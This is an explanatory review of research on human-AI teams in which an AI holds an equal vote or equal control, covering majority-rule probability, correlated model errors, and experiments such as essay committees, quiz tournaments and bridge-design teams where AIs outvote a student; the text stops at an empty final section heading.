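# Human-AI teams with equal decision rights: what controlled studies have found, and why most of them use game-like tasks

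## What does it mean for an AI to have an equal say?

A human-AI team has equal decision rights when the AI's say carries the same formal weight as each person's. The simplest case is a committee of two people and one AI. They discuss the options, each casts one vote, and the option with two votes wins. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Competent but Rigid*, ran committees of this kind, in which two English teachers and an AI ranked three student essays. Under the rules, if both teachers put the same essay first, the AI's vote changed nothing. If they disagreed and the AI sided with one of them, that teacher's choice won.

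Few studies give an AI an equal say. Most research on people deciding with AI leaves the decision to a person. A smaller body of work makes the AI a member of the team, but "equal" can describe very different arrangements, so the results are hard to interpret without a few distinctions.

### The roles an AI can have in a group

In the usual arrangement, the AI recommends and a human decides. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes this adviser set-up as a repeating cycle in which a case comes in, the AI suggests an action, the human decides, and a reward comes back. The reward depends on the human's action, whatever the AI suggested, so the suggestion can affect the result only by changing what the human decides.

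An AI can also be a facilitator, which guides the discussion without taking a position. Zheng and colleagues mention a chatbot, built by Kim and colleagues, that encouraged members of an online group to take part and organised their opinions. Such a system makes no recommendation and has no vote, though it could still affect the outcome by bringing a quiet member into the conversation.

An AI has an equal say in a team when it puts forward its own view, as the human members do, and its vote or moves count the same as theirs. If the AI is the sole decider, people can at most give it information.

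Lawyers who write about company boards draw similar distinctions, but their labels can be misleading. Zheng and colleagues credit the law professor Martin Petrin with three roles for AI on a board. "Assisted" AI only makes suggestions, "advisory" AI shares the decision rights with the human directors, and "autonomous" AI holds those rights by itself. "Advisory" AI is therefore the one that comes close to an equal member, although its name suggests that it only gives advice. Zhao's *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Decisions* uses the same labels but credits them to Anand Rao, and it defines "advisory" more loosely, so that the directors may decide alone or jointly with the AI. Neither definition requires equal shares, so an AI with half a vote or a veto could still be called "advisory".

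Petrin (2019), in *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, expects humans and AI to work together on boards for a period before AI takes over completely, so an equal vote would be temporary. An early example of this joint stage is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which gave an AI a board seat with voting rights in 2025, according to the International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members*.

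Calling a human and an AI a "team" doesn't mean they have an equal say. The 2019 cycle is presented as a model of human-AI teamwork, yet the human always decides. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines teaming by shared goals and coordinated action, with no condition about who decides. Anyone looking for evidence on equal decision rights therefore has to check what happened in each study when the human and the AI disagreed.

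### Voting together and moving separately

Equal decision rights come in two forms. In a shared vote, members vote on one decision and a rule combines their votes into an outcome, as in the essay committee. In parallel control, each member makes its own moves towards a common goal, and the outcome depends on all their moves.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) is a study of parallel control in which participants played the cooperative card game Hanabi with AI partners. Players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited supply of hints to help each other play cards in the right order, for a joint score. The AI chooses its own move on its turn, and its human partner cannot veto it.

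When the AI is an adviser, the result depends on the human's action. Under a shared vote, it depends on the majority of all votes, including the AI's. Under parallel control, it depends on every member's move.

When a team votes, two better votes can cancel a bad one. Under parallel control, a bad move takes effect at once and teammates can only adapt, but nobody is ever outvoted. Most game studies test only parallel control, so they are poor evidence on how people react when a machine helps to overrule them, or on whether an extra vote helps a group do better.

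In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested both something close to parallel control and the adviser set-up with the same people. They ran quiz tournaments with 23 experienced human players and 16 AI systems, in teams of up to three humans and two AIs. On "tossup" questions, any player, human or AI, could buzz in and answer for the team without asking anyone. A correct answer earned 10 points. After a wrong answer, the whole team was shut out of the question, and it lost 5 points if the reader hadn't finished. On "bonus" questions, the humans agreed on a guess, then saw their two AI teammates' guesses, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving the final answer themselves.

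The tossups fall short of full equality because human players could mute an AI teammate between questions, but the AIs could not mute the humans. Muting stopped an AI from buzzing for the rest of the game, so its right to buzz was weaker than a human's, even if the two looked the same until it was muted.

### Majority rule and the pivotal vote

Under majority rule, an option wins if more than half the members vote for it. A vote is pivotal if changing it would change the outcome, given how the others voted. With three members and two options, A and B, a member's vote is pivotal exactly when the other two disagree. Those two can vote in four ways (AA, AB, BA or BB), and they disagree in two of them. Members have an equal say in the formal sense because this count is the same for each of them. An adviser's opinion, by comparison, is pivotal in none of the four cases, while a sole decider's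 vote is pivotal in all of them.

With more than two options, there may be no majority. Three members ranking three essays could each put a different essay first. Under Zheng and colleagues' rules, a group without a majority would return to the discussion and vote again. If that vote also failed, the process would end with no result, but no group needed a second vote.

How often an AI's vote matters in practice depends on how often the people disagree and whether they talk before voting. The count of cases does not show this, because real people do not necessarily split half the time. In seven of the ten essay committees, the teachers started with different rankings and the AI agreed with one of them, so its vote would have been decisive if they had voted immediately. But they discussed first, and in five of those seven groups the dissenting teacher came to agree with the other teacher before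 the vote, so the AI's vote was no longer decisive.

Under majority rule, equality means that each member has one vote, which does not protect humans as a group. A team of one person and two AIs has equal decision rights, but the AIs hold the majority.

### Formal rights and actual influence

The rules determine a team member's formal rights, while its influence is what changes because it is on the team. A member can have either without the other.

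An adviser with no vote can still determine a decision if the voters accept whatever it recommends. Zheng and colleagues cite early research by Foster and Coovert in which a simulated agent's recommendations significantly swayed the decisions of student groups, whether or not the recommendations were true. An AI's influence can also vary widely under the same decision rule. In the quiz tournaments, humans always had the final say, but the rate at which teams adopted AI answers on bonus questions ranged from 28% to 86%.

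The clearest evidence for the opposite case, in which a member has full rights but less than a full say, comes from an experiment in which all the players were human. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a three-person bargaining game. Each round, the players had 12 points to divide, and any two of them could close a deal by agreeing on a split and holding it for ten seconds. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but the same rules applied to everyone.

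In groups with both labels, players labeled as AI joined 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players labeled as human, and earned about 18% less per round. All the players were human and did not know their own labels, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the gap. The other players treated those labeled as AI differently. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the earnings gap to worse terms within agreements and 29% to exclusion from them. A gap remained even in agreements that all three players joined. Checking only whether the "AI" players took part in decisions would therefore miss most of their disadvantage.

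The experiment shows that equal rules are not enough to produce an equal say. It measured how much a player lost by being labelled an AI, in a game where each player wanted points for themselves. A team with a common goal has less reason to take advantage of one of its members, and a real AI might bargain differently from a person.

### The hidden person behind the AI

The bargaining game is related to the Wizard-of-Oz study, a common method in this field in which a hidden person operates all or part of what participants take to be an AI. The method is named after the wizard in L. Frank Baum's story, who is really a man working a machine behind a screen. Researchers use it to study how people respond to a system that nobody can yet build or that would be too unreliable to test.

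How much the hidden person does varies, which affects what the results mean. At one extreme, a human improvises everything, and participants react to human intelligence presented as a machine's. Zheng and colleagues chose a more constrained version because speech technology at the time could not follow a live discussion. A trained model produced the essay scores and the sentences offered as evidence for them. The hidden researcher recognised what the teachers were asking, picked from prepared templates, and chose when the AI should ask a question. These limits make the AI more realistic for its date, but complaints about a stiff or repetitive partner are partly about the templates, which a current language model would not need.

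### What the studies measure

Studies measure trust either by asking people about it or by observing their behavior. After the essay committee, teachers rated their agreement with statements such as "I found AESER trustworthy" (AESER was the AI's name) on a seven-point scale, then rated the same statements about the other teacher. A middling score for an AI is hard to interpret without a human colleague's score for comparison. The Hanabi study had each participant play with two different AIs and summed seven questionnaire items to measure which partner they preferred. Preference is close to trust but distinct from it, because people can enjoy playing with an unreliable partner.

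Gor and colleagues instead looked at behaviour, recording which AIs a team drafted before a game, when it muted one, and whether it took up an AI's answer. Mistakes lose points, so teams gain nothing by being polite. But behaviour mixes trust with self-interest, since a strong team may mute a decent AI simply because its own players are better. Muted AIs also still offered suggestions on the bonus questions, so a team could distrust an AI's judgement about when to buzz but value its knowledge, and a single trust score would not separate the two.

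The standard way to measure an AI's influence is to record people's votes before and after they hear from it. But it can be hard to tell who caused a change. In a committee of three, a teacher who switches to the AI's ranking may have been persuaded by the other teacher, and several teachers who switched said they had been. The quiz design avoids some of this problem because the humans had already conferred and agreed on a guess before they saw the AIs' answers. However, they still got to think about the question again, and people sometimes improve on a second try without help. In 5.5% of the cases where neither the humans nor the AIs were right at first, the team ended on the correct answer. A comparison group that reconsidered without seeing any AI answer would separate the AIs' influence from the effect of a second try.

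Performance is measured by score in a game and by accuracy in a task with known answers. Either measure works only if it covers the whole team. In the Hanabi data, some AIs outscored their rivals when playing with AI partners but scored lower than those rivals when playing with people. Zheng and colleagues point out that essay ranking has no correct result, and they studied how the committees worked rather than how well they ranked.

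### Where researchers have tried equality

Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had studied equal partnerships between humans and AI "mainly in game-like simulated environments". Such settings have fixed rules, a score and no consequences outside the study. When the task came from real life, most studies made the AI an assistant. The evidence on equal partnerships therefore comes largely from different experiments than the evidence on real decisions. Combining the two requires assuming that people treat an AI partner in a card game roughly as they would treat one on a committee.

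The remark comes from a survey of related work and cites two studies for the game-like part, so it is an informed impression more than a count. Later reviews are consistent with it. Lou and colleagues found in 2025 that information systems research still mainly treated AI as a tool rather than a nearly full teammate. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) comes closest to a count. It reviewed 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 on decision-making with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and sorted the models' roles into 17 types. None of the 17 is a member with a vote. The nearest are a second opinion, a counterargument to a decision someone has already reached, and a "consensus generator" that gathers a group's opinions or helps it to agree. The review excluded systems meant to bypass human intervention, so no sole decider appears on the list, but an AI that voted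 alongside people would have qualified.

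## When should an equal vote help, and when should it hurt?

According to basic probability, the value of an AI's vote to a team depends on how often each member is right and how often members are wrong about the same cases.

Suppose a team of one human and two AIs has to choose between two options, one of which is right. The human is right 70% of the time and each AI 80% of the time. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't change the chance that another makes one.

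### Three independent votes

Under majority rule, the team is right if at least two members are right. Call their accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃. All three are right with probability p₁p₂p₃. The first two are right and the third wrong with probability p₁p₂(1 − p₃), and the other two pairs work the same way. Adding up these four cases gives the team's accuracy:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

For the example team, this is 0.56 + 0.56 + 0.64 − 0.896 = 0.864, so the team is right 86.4% of the time, more often than any of its members.

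The human is the weakest member, yet the team beats a single AI only because of the human's votes when the two AIs disagree. The AIs are both right in 64% of cases, both wrong in 4%, and split in the other 32%. When they split, the human decides and is right 70% of the time, which adds 22.4 points and brings the team to 86.4%. A coin toss would add only 16 points, leaving the team at 80%, the same as one AI. So adding a human to two equally good AIs helps if the human is right more than half the time when the AIs split.

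Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, applies to voters who are independent, equally accurate, and each right more than half the time. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to choose correctly by majority vote, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. If each voter is right 65% of the time, the majority is right 80.0% of the time in a group of seven and 88.7% in a group of fifteen.

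The theorem is sound, but real groups rarely meet its conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the idea that huge groups are infallible as untenable. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are in basic tension. For example, giving every voter the same good evidence makes each of them more accurate, but when that evidence is misleading, they all make the same mistake.

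### A weak member and the best weights

Now suppose that one of the two AIs is right only 40% of the time. The formula gives the team an accuracy of 71.2%, which is lower than the good AI's accuracy alone. The human and the bad AI wrongly outvote the good AI in 14.4% of cases and correct it in only 5.6%.

This bad AI is right less than half the time, but a somewhat better one would also hurt the team. If the human is right 70% of the time and the good AI 80%, the second AI must be right about 63% of the time for the team to match the good AI alone.

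A team that knows its members' accuracies can avoid this problem by weighting their votes. Suppose options A and B are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. After one vote for A from a member with accuracy p, the odds that A is right are p/(1 − p) to one. If that member is right 80% of the time, the odds are four to one.

When errors are independent, the odds from different votes multiply, so their logarithms add. The team should therefore give each member the weight log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that member's probability of being right, and choose the option with the larger total weight. Nitzan and Paroush derived weights of this kind in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982).

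With natural logarithms, the good AI has a weight of 1.39, the human 0.85 and the bad AI −0.41. The negative weight means the team should count the bad AI's vote for the opposite option. Even when the human and the reversed vote agree, their combined weight is about 1.25, less than the good AI's 1.39. The good AI therefore decides every case and the team scores 80%, the highest score that any combination of these three votes can achieve.

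Equal votes are best when members are independent and equally accurate, and they can be best even when accuracies differ. For three independent members who are all better than chance, equal votes are best unless one member's weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two. In the original team, each AI's weight of 1.39 is well below the combined weight of the other AI and the human, so the best weights would give the same decisions as equal votes. In a committee of two humans at 70% and one AI, equal votes are best until the AI's accuracy passes about 84.5%. Above that, the AI is more likely to be right than two humans who both vote against it.

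How often equal votes are best depends on how much members' accuracy varies. *Between the expert and majority rules*, by Berend and Sapir, reports a simulation by Nitzan and Paroush that drew members' accuracies at random between 50% and 100%. With three members, following the most accurate one alone was best 67.5% of the time, and equal votes were best the other 32.5%. With five members, equal votes were best only 2.2% of the time. These figures don't measure how much more accurate the best rule was, and the difference may be small.

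The best rule also requires knowing how accurate each member is. A developer can score an AI on thousands of past cases, but many people's records are too short to show whether they are right 70% or 80% of the time. Equal votes don't require these estimates, which is a good reason to use them when nobody knows who is better.

### When AIs make the same mistakes

If the two 80% AIs always agree, the human's vote never changes the result and the team scores 80%, the same as one AI. That is worse than a human who is right 85% of the time would do alone. If the two AIs were independent, a team with the same human would score 91.2%.

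Real AIs fall somewhere between independent and identical. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both are wrong with probability

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent. For two AIs that each err 20% of the time, a correlation of 1 means they err on exactly the same cases.

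*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With that correlation, the two AIs in the example would both be wrong in about 10% of cases instead of 4%. The human's vote would decide about 20% of cases instead of 32%, and the team would be right in 83.9% of cases instead of 86.4%.

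So correlation of this size removes only some of the benefit of the extra vote. However, the calculation assumes that the human is still right 70% of the time when the AIs disagree. If those cases are harder for people too, and the human gets only half of them right, the gain over one AI disappears. The human's accuracy when the AIs disagree therefore matters more than their overall accuracy.

In larger panels of AIs, the loss can be severe. Kohli used a formula in which n votes with average correlation ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Nine votes at 0.39 are worth about 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. On the sentence task, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Independent voters with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two similar tasks, the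 best member beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Weighting the votes did little to help. Even when they used the correct answers to set the weights, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

Kohli also estimated that panels of human annotators had roughly twice as many effective votes as the AI panel. But this comparison favours people, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of the 100 human annotators had chosen. The estimate also treated the annotators as interchangeable.

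Correlated errors can hurt a vote further when a question has more than two options. Independent mistakes tend to scatter across the wrong options, so they seldom form a majority. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes clustered on the same wrong options. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

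*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that on questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the right answer received at least one vote but lost.

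There is only weak evidence that choosing AIs from different developers helps. Gorbett and colleagues inferred 15 models' verdicts on true and false claims from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example team, that would raise accuracy only from 84.1% to 84.7%. In the study's data, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Choosing a more accurate second AI may matter more than choosing one from a different developer.

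Models can all fail on the same problem even when the average correlation between pairs is low. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems and found that all of them missed the same 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2.3%. No vote among those models could have scored above 94.8%, because a vote cannot produce an answer that no member gave. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, so the exact rate is uncertain.

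A human who knows the answer to such a problem could help, but their single vote can't outweigh those of two AIs. In the example team, the human is right but outvoted in 2.8% of cases if errors are independent, and in about 7% if their correlation is 0.39.

### One AI and two humans

A committee of two humans and one AI avoids that problem because every majority includes at least one human. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a version of this committee that takes less human work. One human and one AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second human decides.

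The result is the same as a majority vote by all three, because the tree skips the second human's vote only when it could not change the outcome.

Suppose a human and an AI judge each case, and a second human decides when they disagree. Each human is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, with independent errors. The first human and the AI are both right in 56% of cases. They disagree in 38%, and the second human decides 70% of those correctly, adding 26.6 percentage points. The total is 82.6%, compared with 78.4% for a majority of three humans and 80% for the AI alone. This procedure needs an average of 1.38 human judgements per case, compared with 2.42 for three humans who stop as soon as two agree.

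Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets that contained separate human and AI judgements and known answers. They combined the judgements afterwards, so nobody in the data had worked with the AI.

| Task | Cases | People | AI | Gain over a three-human majority, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 157 dermatologists | Image classifier | 10.4 |
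| Skin cancer, other images | 100 | 145 dermatologists | Image classifier | 8.5 |
| Detecting deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | Video classifier | 7.9 |
| Predicting criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 400 | Simple statistical model | 2.3 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | Statistical forecasting model | 10.4 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | Language model | 4.5 |

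The tree used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than a three-human majority. It also beat majorities of 15 humans on all six tasks. These results use the AI settings that made the tree most accurate, which could overstate its performance, but the differences held when Berger and colleagues chose the settings on some cases and tested them on others.

The AI alone did better than the tree on every task. This becomes more likely as AIs improve, because the AI's vote decides the outcome only when the humans disagree. With humans at 70% accuracy, that happens in 42% of cases, so each extra point of AI accuracy adds only 0.42 points to the team's. An AI at 95% would lift the tree to just 88.9%. The same limit reduces the damage from a bad AI, since one at 40% would leave the tree at 65.8%.

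If an AI is known to be much more accurate than the people, that is a reason to let it decide. Berger and colleagues defend the tree on other grounds, including accountability, legal requirements, public trust and the risk of unexpected AI failures. These are reasons to keep a human in the decision even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate.

The value of an AI's vote also depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the humans' mistakes. In five of the six datasets, humans agreed with each other more than with the AI, after allowing for the agreement expected by chance. Research on combined diagnoses by doctors and AI has found the same tendency. When two humans share many mistakes, a third human adds little, and an AI can be a better third member even if it is slightly less accurate than the humans. When humans and AI make nearly the same decisions, however, the tree cannot beat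 both the human majority and the AI.

Operators can also choose which kind of error an AI makes, an advantage that a human's vote usually lacks. In cancer screening, they can change the balance between missed cancers and false alarms without changing the voting rule, for example by setting the AI to flag a case at the slightest suspicion. At one extreme, the AI always votes "cancer", so only one human has to agree to flag the case. At the other, it always votes "no cancer", so both humans must vote "cancer" to flag it.

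### What happens when everyone follows the expert

All these calculations assume that members vote according to their own judgement. A laboratory experiment with human committees suggests they might not if they had already heard from an AI they considered an expert.

In *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017), committees of seven or fifteen people voted on whether a prize was in a blue or a yellow box. Each member received a private hint that was right 65% of the time. In some committees, everyone also saw the same public hint, which was right 70% of the time. Members knew these figures, and all of them gained if the majority chose correctly. The public hint represented expert advice, though the instructions never called it that.

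The public hint was more accurate than any one private hint but less accurate than all the private hints combined. If everyone followed the public hint, the committee would be right only 70% of the time. In the most efficient equilibrium that Kawamura and Vlaseros analysed, members whose private hint conflicted with the public one would follow the private hint 94% of the time in committees of seven and 97% of the time in committees of fifteen.

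In practice, they did so only 35% and 31% of the time. The majority decision matched the public hint in 97.8% of rounds in committees of seven and in every round in committees of fifteen. Committees of fifteen were right 70.0% of the time with the public hint and 82.8% without it. In committees of seven, the public hint made no significant difference to accuracy, partly because members without it sometimes voted against their own private hints. Members saw the results after each of 60 rounds, but their reliance on the public hint hardly changed.

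Kawamura and Vlaseros ran further sessions to find out why. When the public hint was right only 60% of the time, members with conflicting hints followed their private hint 82% of the time, so they were not just following whatever everyone could see. Many failed to grasp how much a group gains by pooling weak information. In the main version, 60% of participants said a computer should cast all fifteen votes by the 70% public hint rather than by the private hints. Even those who understood the benefit of pooling could do little to change the outcome, because the others had already formed a majority.

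If people treat an AI like this public hint, its influence will depend on how accurate they believe it is, whatever its true accuracy. An AI they believe to be somewhat better than themselves will decide nearly everything. The loss should be greatest in large committees, where more human information goes to waste. An AI they believe to be worse should have much less influence. Participants in the experiment knew how accurate each hint was, but people working with an AI often have to guess.

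An AI with a vote needs even less deference to control a team's decisions than the public hint did, because the hint had no vote. In a committee of two humans and one AI, the AI decides every outcome if just one human always follows it. If each human is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, this lowers the team's accuracy only from 82.6% to 80%. But if that human wrongly trusts an AI that is right 40% of the time, the team's accuracy falls from 65.8% to 40%.

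The comparison is limited because the public hint came without reasons and members could not discuss it. An AI that explains its view gives people a chance to spot its mistakes, but it may also be more persuasive.

One way to preserve independent judgement is to show the expert information to only some members before the vote, as Kawamura and Vlaseros (2015) suggested in an earlier version of *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*. In the hybrid confirmation tree, the first human judges without seeing the AI's answer. The second human, who breaks ties, also needs to judge independently, because if the tie-breaker always sides with the AI, the AI's answer always wins. In the six datasets, the tie-breakers had judged each case separately, without knowing there was a tie to break.

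## What happens when AI teammates can outvote a person?

In the essay committees, the AI could win a vote only if a teacher agreed with it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reversed the numbers, putting one person on a team with two AIs and giving each member one vote, so the AIs could overrule the person whenever they agreed with each other. Their study is probably the most direct test of a shared vote so far.

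The participants were 175 undergraduate engineering students, according to Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You* (2025). Each student worked through 30 rounds of bridge design with two AI teammates called Alex and Taylor.

### One round of the experiment

The team was designing a truss, a framework of bars joined at their ends and used to support many bridges. In each round, the team faced a new design problem and chose the next change to the structure.

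Each of the three members proposed a change, then voted independently for one of the proposals. The team made the change that won the majority and then learned whether it had helped or hurt the bridge.

If the student wants to thicken one bar but both AIs vote to add a new one, the team adds the new bar, and the student cannot veto it. Unlike the essay committees, the bridge teams had no discussion, so the experiment shows how people react to being outvoted without a debate beforehand. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the setting is less like a committee meeting.

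Hu and colleagues had the AIs outvote the student in some rounds and agree with the student in others. They also varied the AIs' performance, so that some teams included an AI that was often wrong.

Controlling the AIs' votes makes it easier to separate the effect of being outvoted from the effect of making a mistake. If two accurate AIs voted freely, they would outvote students mainly when the students were wrong. But because the votes are controlled, the experiment cannot show how often AIs would outvote people in practice.

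### Confidence and emotion after losing a vote

Hu and colleagues found that students' self-confidence did not consistently fall when the team's choice was better than their own, or rise when the team's choice was worse. Their confidence would have changed this way if they had learned from the results.

One possible reason is that the feedback covered only the team's choice. An outvoted student could see that the AIs' idea had weakened the bridge, but not whether their own idea would have strengthened it.

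Psychology Today reports that students became more self-confident when poorly performing AIs outvoted them. An earlier experiment suggests that much of this extra confidence would have been misplaced. In *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022) analysed data from 100 mechanical engineering students who worked on a similar truss task. The students' average scores imply that they chose a helpful change only about a third of the time before they saw any AI suggestion. If students in the voting experiment were about as good, and their errors were independent of the AIs', their own ideas would also have failed in about two thirds of the rounds in which the AIs outvoted them with a bad idea.

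Students did not feel strong negative emotions about being outvoted when the team's decision turned out well. This is weak evidence of how people feel when AIs overrule them and turn out to be wrong, which is when resentment seems most likely.

Psychology Today contrasts the students' calm with research on all-human teams, where conflict can provoke negative emotions. But all the students had AI teammates, so the experiment cannot show whether people mind being outvoted by AIs less than by other people. The low stakes could also explain the calm, since nobody would have to build the bridge. An engineer who would be held responsible if a real bridge collapsed might react differently.

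### How much damage one bad AI can do

Hu and colleagues also found that a single low-performing AI could significantly worsen the team's performance. The majority-vote formula gives an idea of how large the effect could be, using accuracy levels from the earlier truss study as an example. The AI in that study was right 80% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other, though the voting experiment may have used different levels.

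Suppose a student who is right a third of the time works with two AIs that are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote would be right about 75% of the time. If an AI that is right 20% of the time replaced one of the two AIs, accuracy would fall to 39%. If both were replaced by such AIs, it would fall to 15%.

The mixed team does so badly because its two AIs disagree in 68% of rounds, compared with 32% for two good AIs. The student's vote decides the result whenever the AIs disagree, so having a bad AI on the team gives the student more power, and the student is usually wrong.

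The calculation treats each round as a choice between a right and a wrong option. It also assumes that students stick to their own ideas, though they could vote for a teammate's proposal. A student who worked out which AI was reliable could always vote with it, and the mixed team would then be right 80% of the time. So the damage depends heavily on whether people can tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one.

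### Taking the blame for an AI's mistakes

Earlier experiments by members of the same research group suggest that people are not very good at this. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied people solving chess puzzles with an AI adviser. According to the description published with the data, each of the 100 participants solved 30 puzzles. For each one, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned how good it was. They then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. During the session, the AI's accuracy dropped without warning from 80% to 20% for some participants and rose from 20% to 80% for the others, also without warning.

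Participants' decisions to accept the AI's suggestions depended on their confidence in themselves, not in the AI. Working with a poor AI also lowered their self-confidence. Chong and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which a participant accepts a bad suggestion, sees the move fail and concludes that they are bad at chess. They then trust their own judgement less and are more likely to accept the next bad suggestion.

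The truss study followed nearly the same steps, but its results fit this explanation less well. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that poor performance changed students' confidence in the AI, so they held some of its mistakes against it. At first, their self-confidence did not depend on the AI's accuracy, but it fell after the accuracy changed, even when the AI had improved. Students can hardly have been blaming themselves for the AI's mistakes when it was making fewer of them, so the evidence for self-blame comes mainly from chess.

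Over the first 20 problems of the truss task, before the AI's accuracy changed, Chong and colleagues found that less confident students relied more on the AI that was right 20% of the time. More confident students working with that AI tended to finish with higher scores. With the AI that was right 80% of the time, self-confidence had no significant relationship with either reliance or score.

These are correlations, so a run of bad results could be a cause of a student's low confidence as well as an effect. But students who were less confident before the first problem also relied more on the bad AI, and bad results during the task cannot explain that.

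### What a binding vote changes

In the chess and truss studies, the human could always reject the AI's suggestion, so a confident, competent person could protect the team from a bad AI. Among the students working with the bad AI, the more competent ones got better final scores.

Two AIs with binding votes remove that protection. If both back a bad change, even the best student on the course cannot stop it. They can also pass a good change that a stubborn student would otherwise block. When the AIs back different proposals, the student must decide which, if either, to believe. Participants in the earlier studies had only one AI, so they never faced that choice.

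A binding vote may also give people less reason to blame themselves. An outvoted student opposed the choice and can reasonably blame the AIs, whereas someone who accepts bad advice chose to do so. This would fit the report that students' self-confidence rose when poor AIs outvoted them. It would also make the cycle from the chess study less likely, though people could become too sure of their own ideas instead.

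This explanation is based on comparing experiments that used different tasks, so it is only a plausible guess. A proper test would give everyone the same task and the same AIs, and make the AIs' votes binding for only some of the participants.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) compared three roles for an AI: adviser, peer collaborator, and decision maker under human supervision. It measured people's self-confidence when they worked alone, then with the AI, then alone again. People's confidence moved towards the confidence that the AI displayed, and the effect persisted after they stopped working with it. The effect on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy depended on the AI's role. A teammate can therefore change a person's self-confidence just by seeming sure or unsure, even if nobody is assigning blame.

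### Blame when the results come late

Students in the bridge experiment learned the result of each vote immediately. On a real project, the result may come only after many decisions, with different AIs responsible for different parts of the work. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem with a naval strategy game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. The AIs in the game were advisers, so the study is about how people assign blame among several AIs rather than how they share a vote with them.

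Each player commanded five aircraft, which they could use to defend their own carrier or attack the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI recommended how many aircraft should defend and another recommended how many should attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide. Players could watch a running score, but the final result depended on a series of connected decisions. The analysis covered 26 people, who each played six games.

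Both AIs gave imperfect advice, but the defensive AI's advice hurt scores more. It favoured sending several defenders as soon as the enemy arrived, while the players with the best scores sent them later and more gradually. The attacking AI favoured attacking early, but the timing of attacks had less effect on the score. A player who lost after following both AIs would therefore have gained most by defending differently.

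Many players changed their attack instead. After a bad game, those who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. They were more likely to keep attacking early after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players tended to blame one of the AIs for a failure and often blamed the wrong one.

Players also reacted more strongly to losses than to gains. After heavy losses, they shifted towards more defensive strategies, while large wins led to little change. The difference was statistically significant for games with scores of at least 4 points above or below zero, but not when Parakh and Feigh included games won or lost by as little as 1 point.

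This pattern differs from the self-blame in the chess study, perhaps because players could also blame a second AI. Earlier research by Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, which Parakh and Feigh cite, found that people tend to share responsibility for good outcomes but blame bad ones on a single party, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI.

However, the naval game is weak evidence about blame. Attack and defence drew on the same five aircraft, and Parakh and Feigh suggest that players who delayed an attack may have been trying to keep more aircraft for defence. If so, players may have correctly seen that their defence was failing and chosen a poor way to fix it, without blaming the attacking AI. The study also had no group that received immediate feedback on each decision, so it cannot show that delayed feedback caused the mistakes.

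After every game, Parakh and Feigh had players rate their trust in each AI and answer questions about when its suggestions had been wrong. These responses may be more direct evidence about blame than the players' moves, but Parakh and Feigh based their conclusions about blame on the moves alone.

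## What happens when an AI argues and votes alongside professionals?

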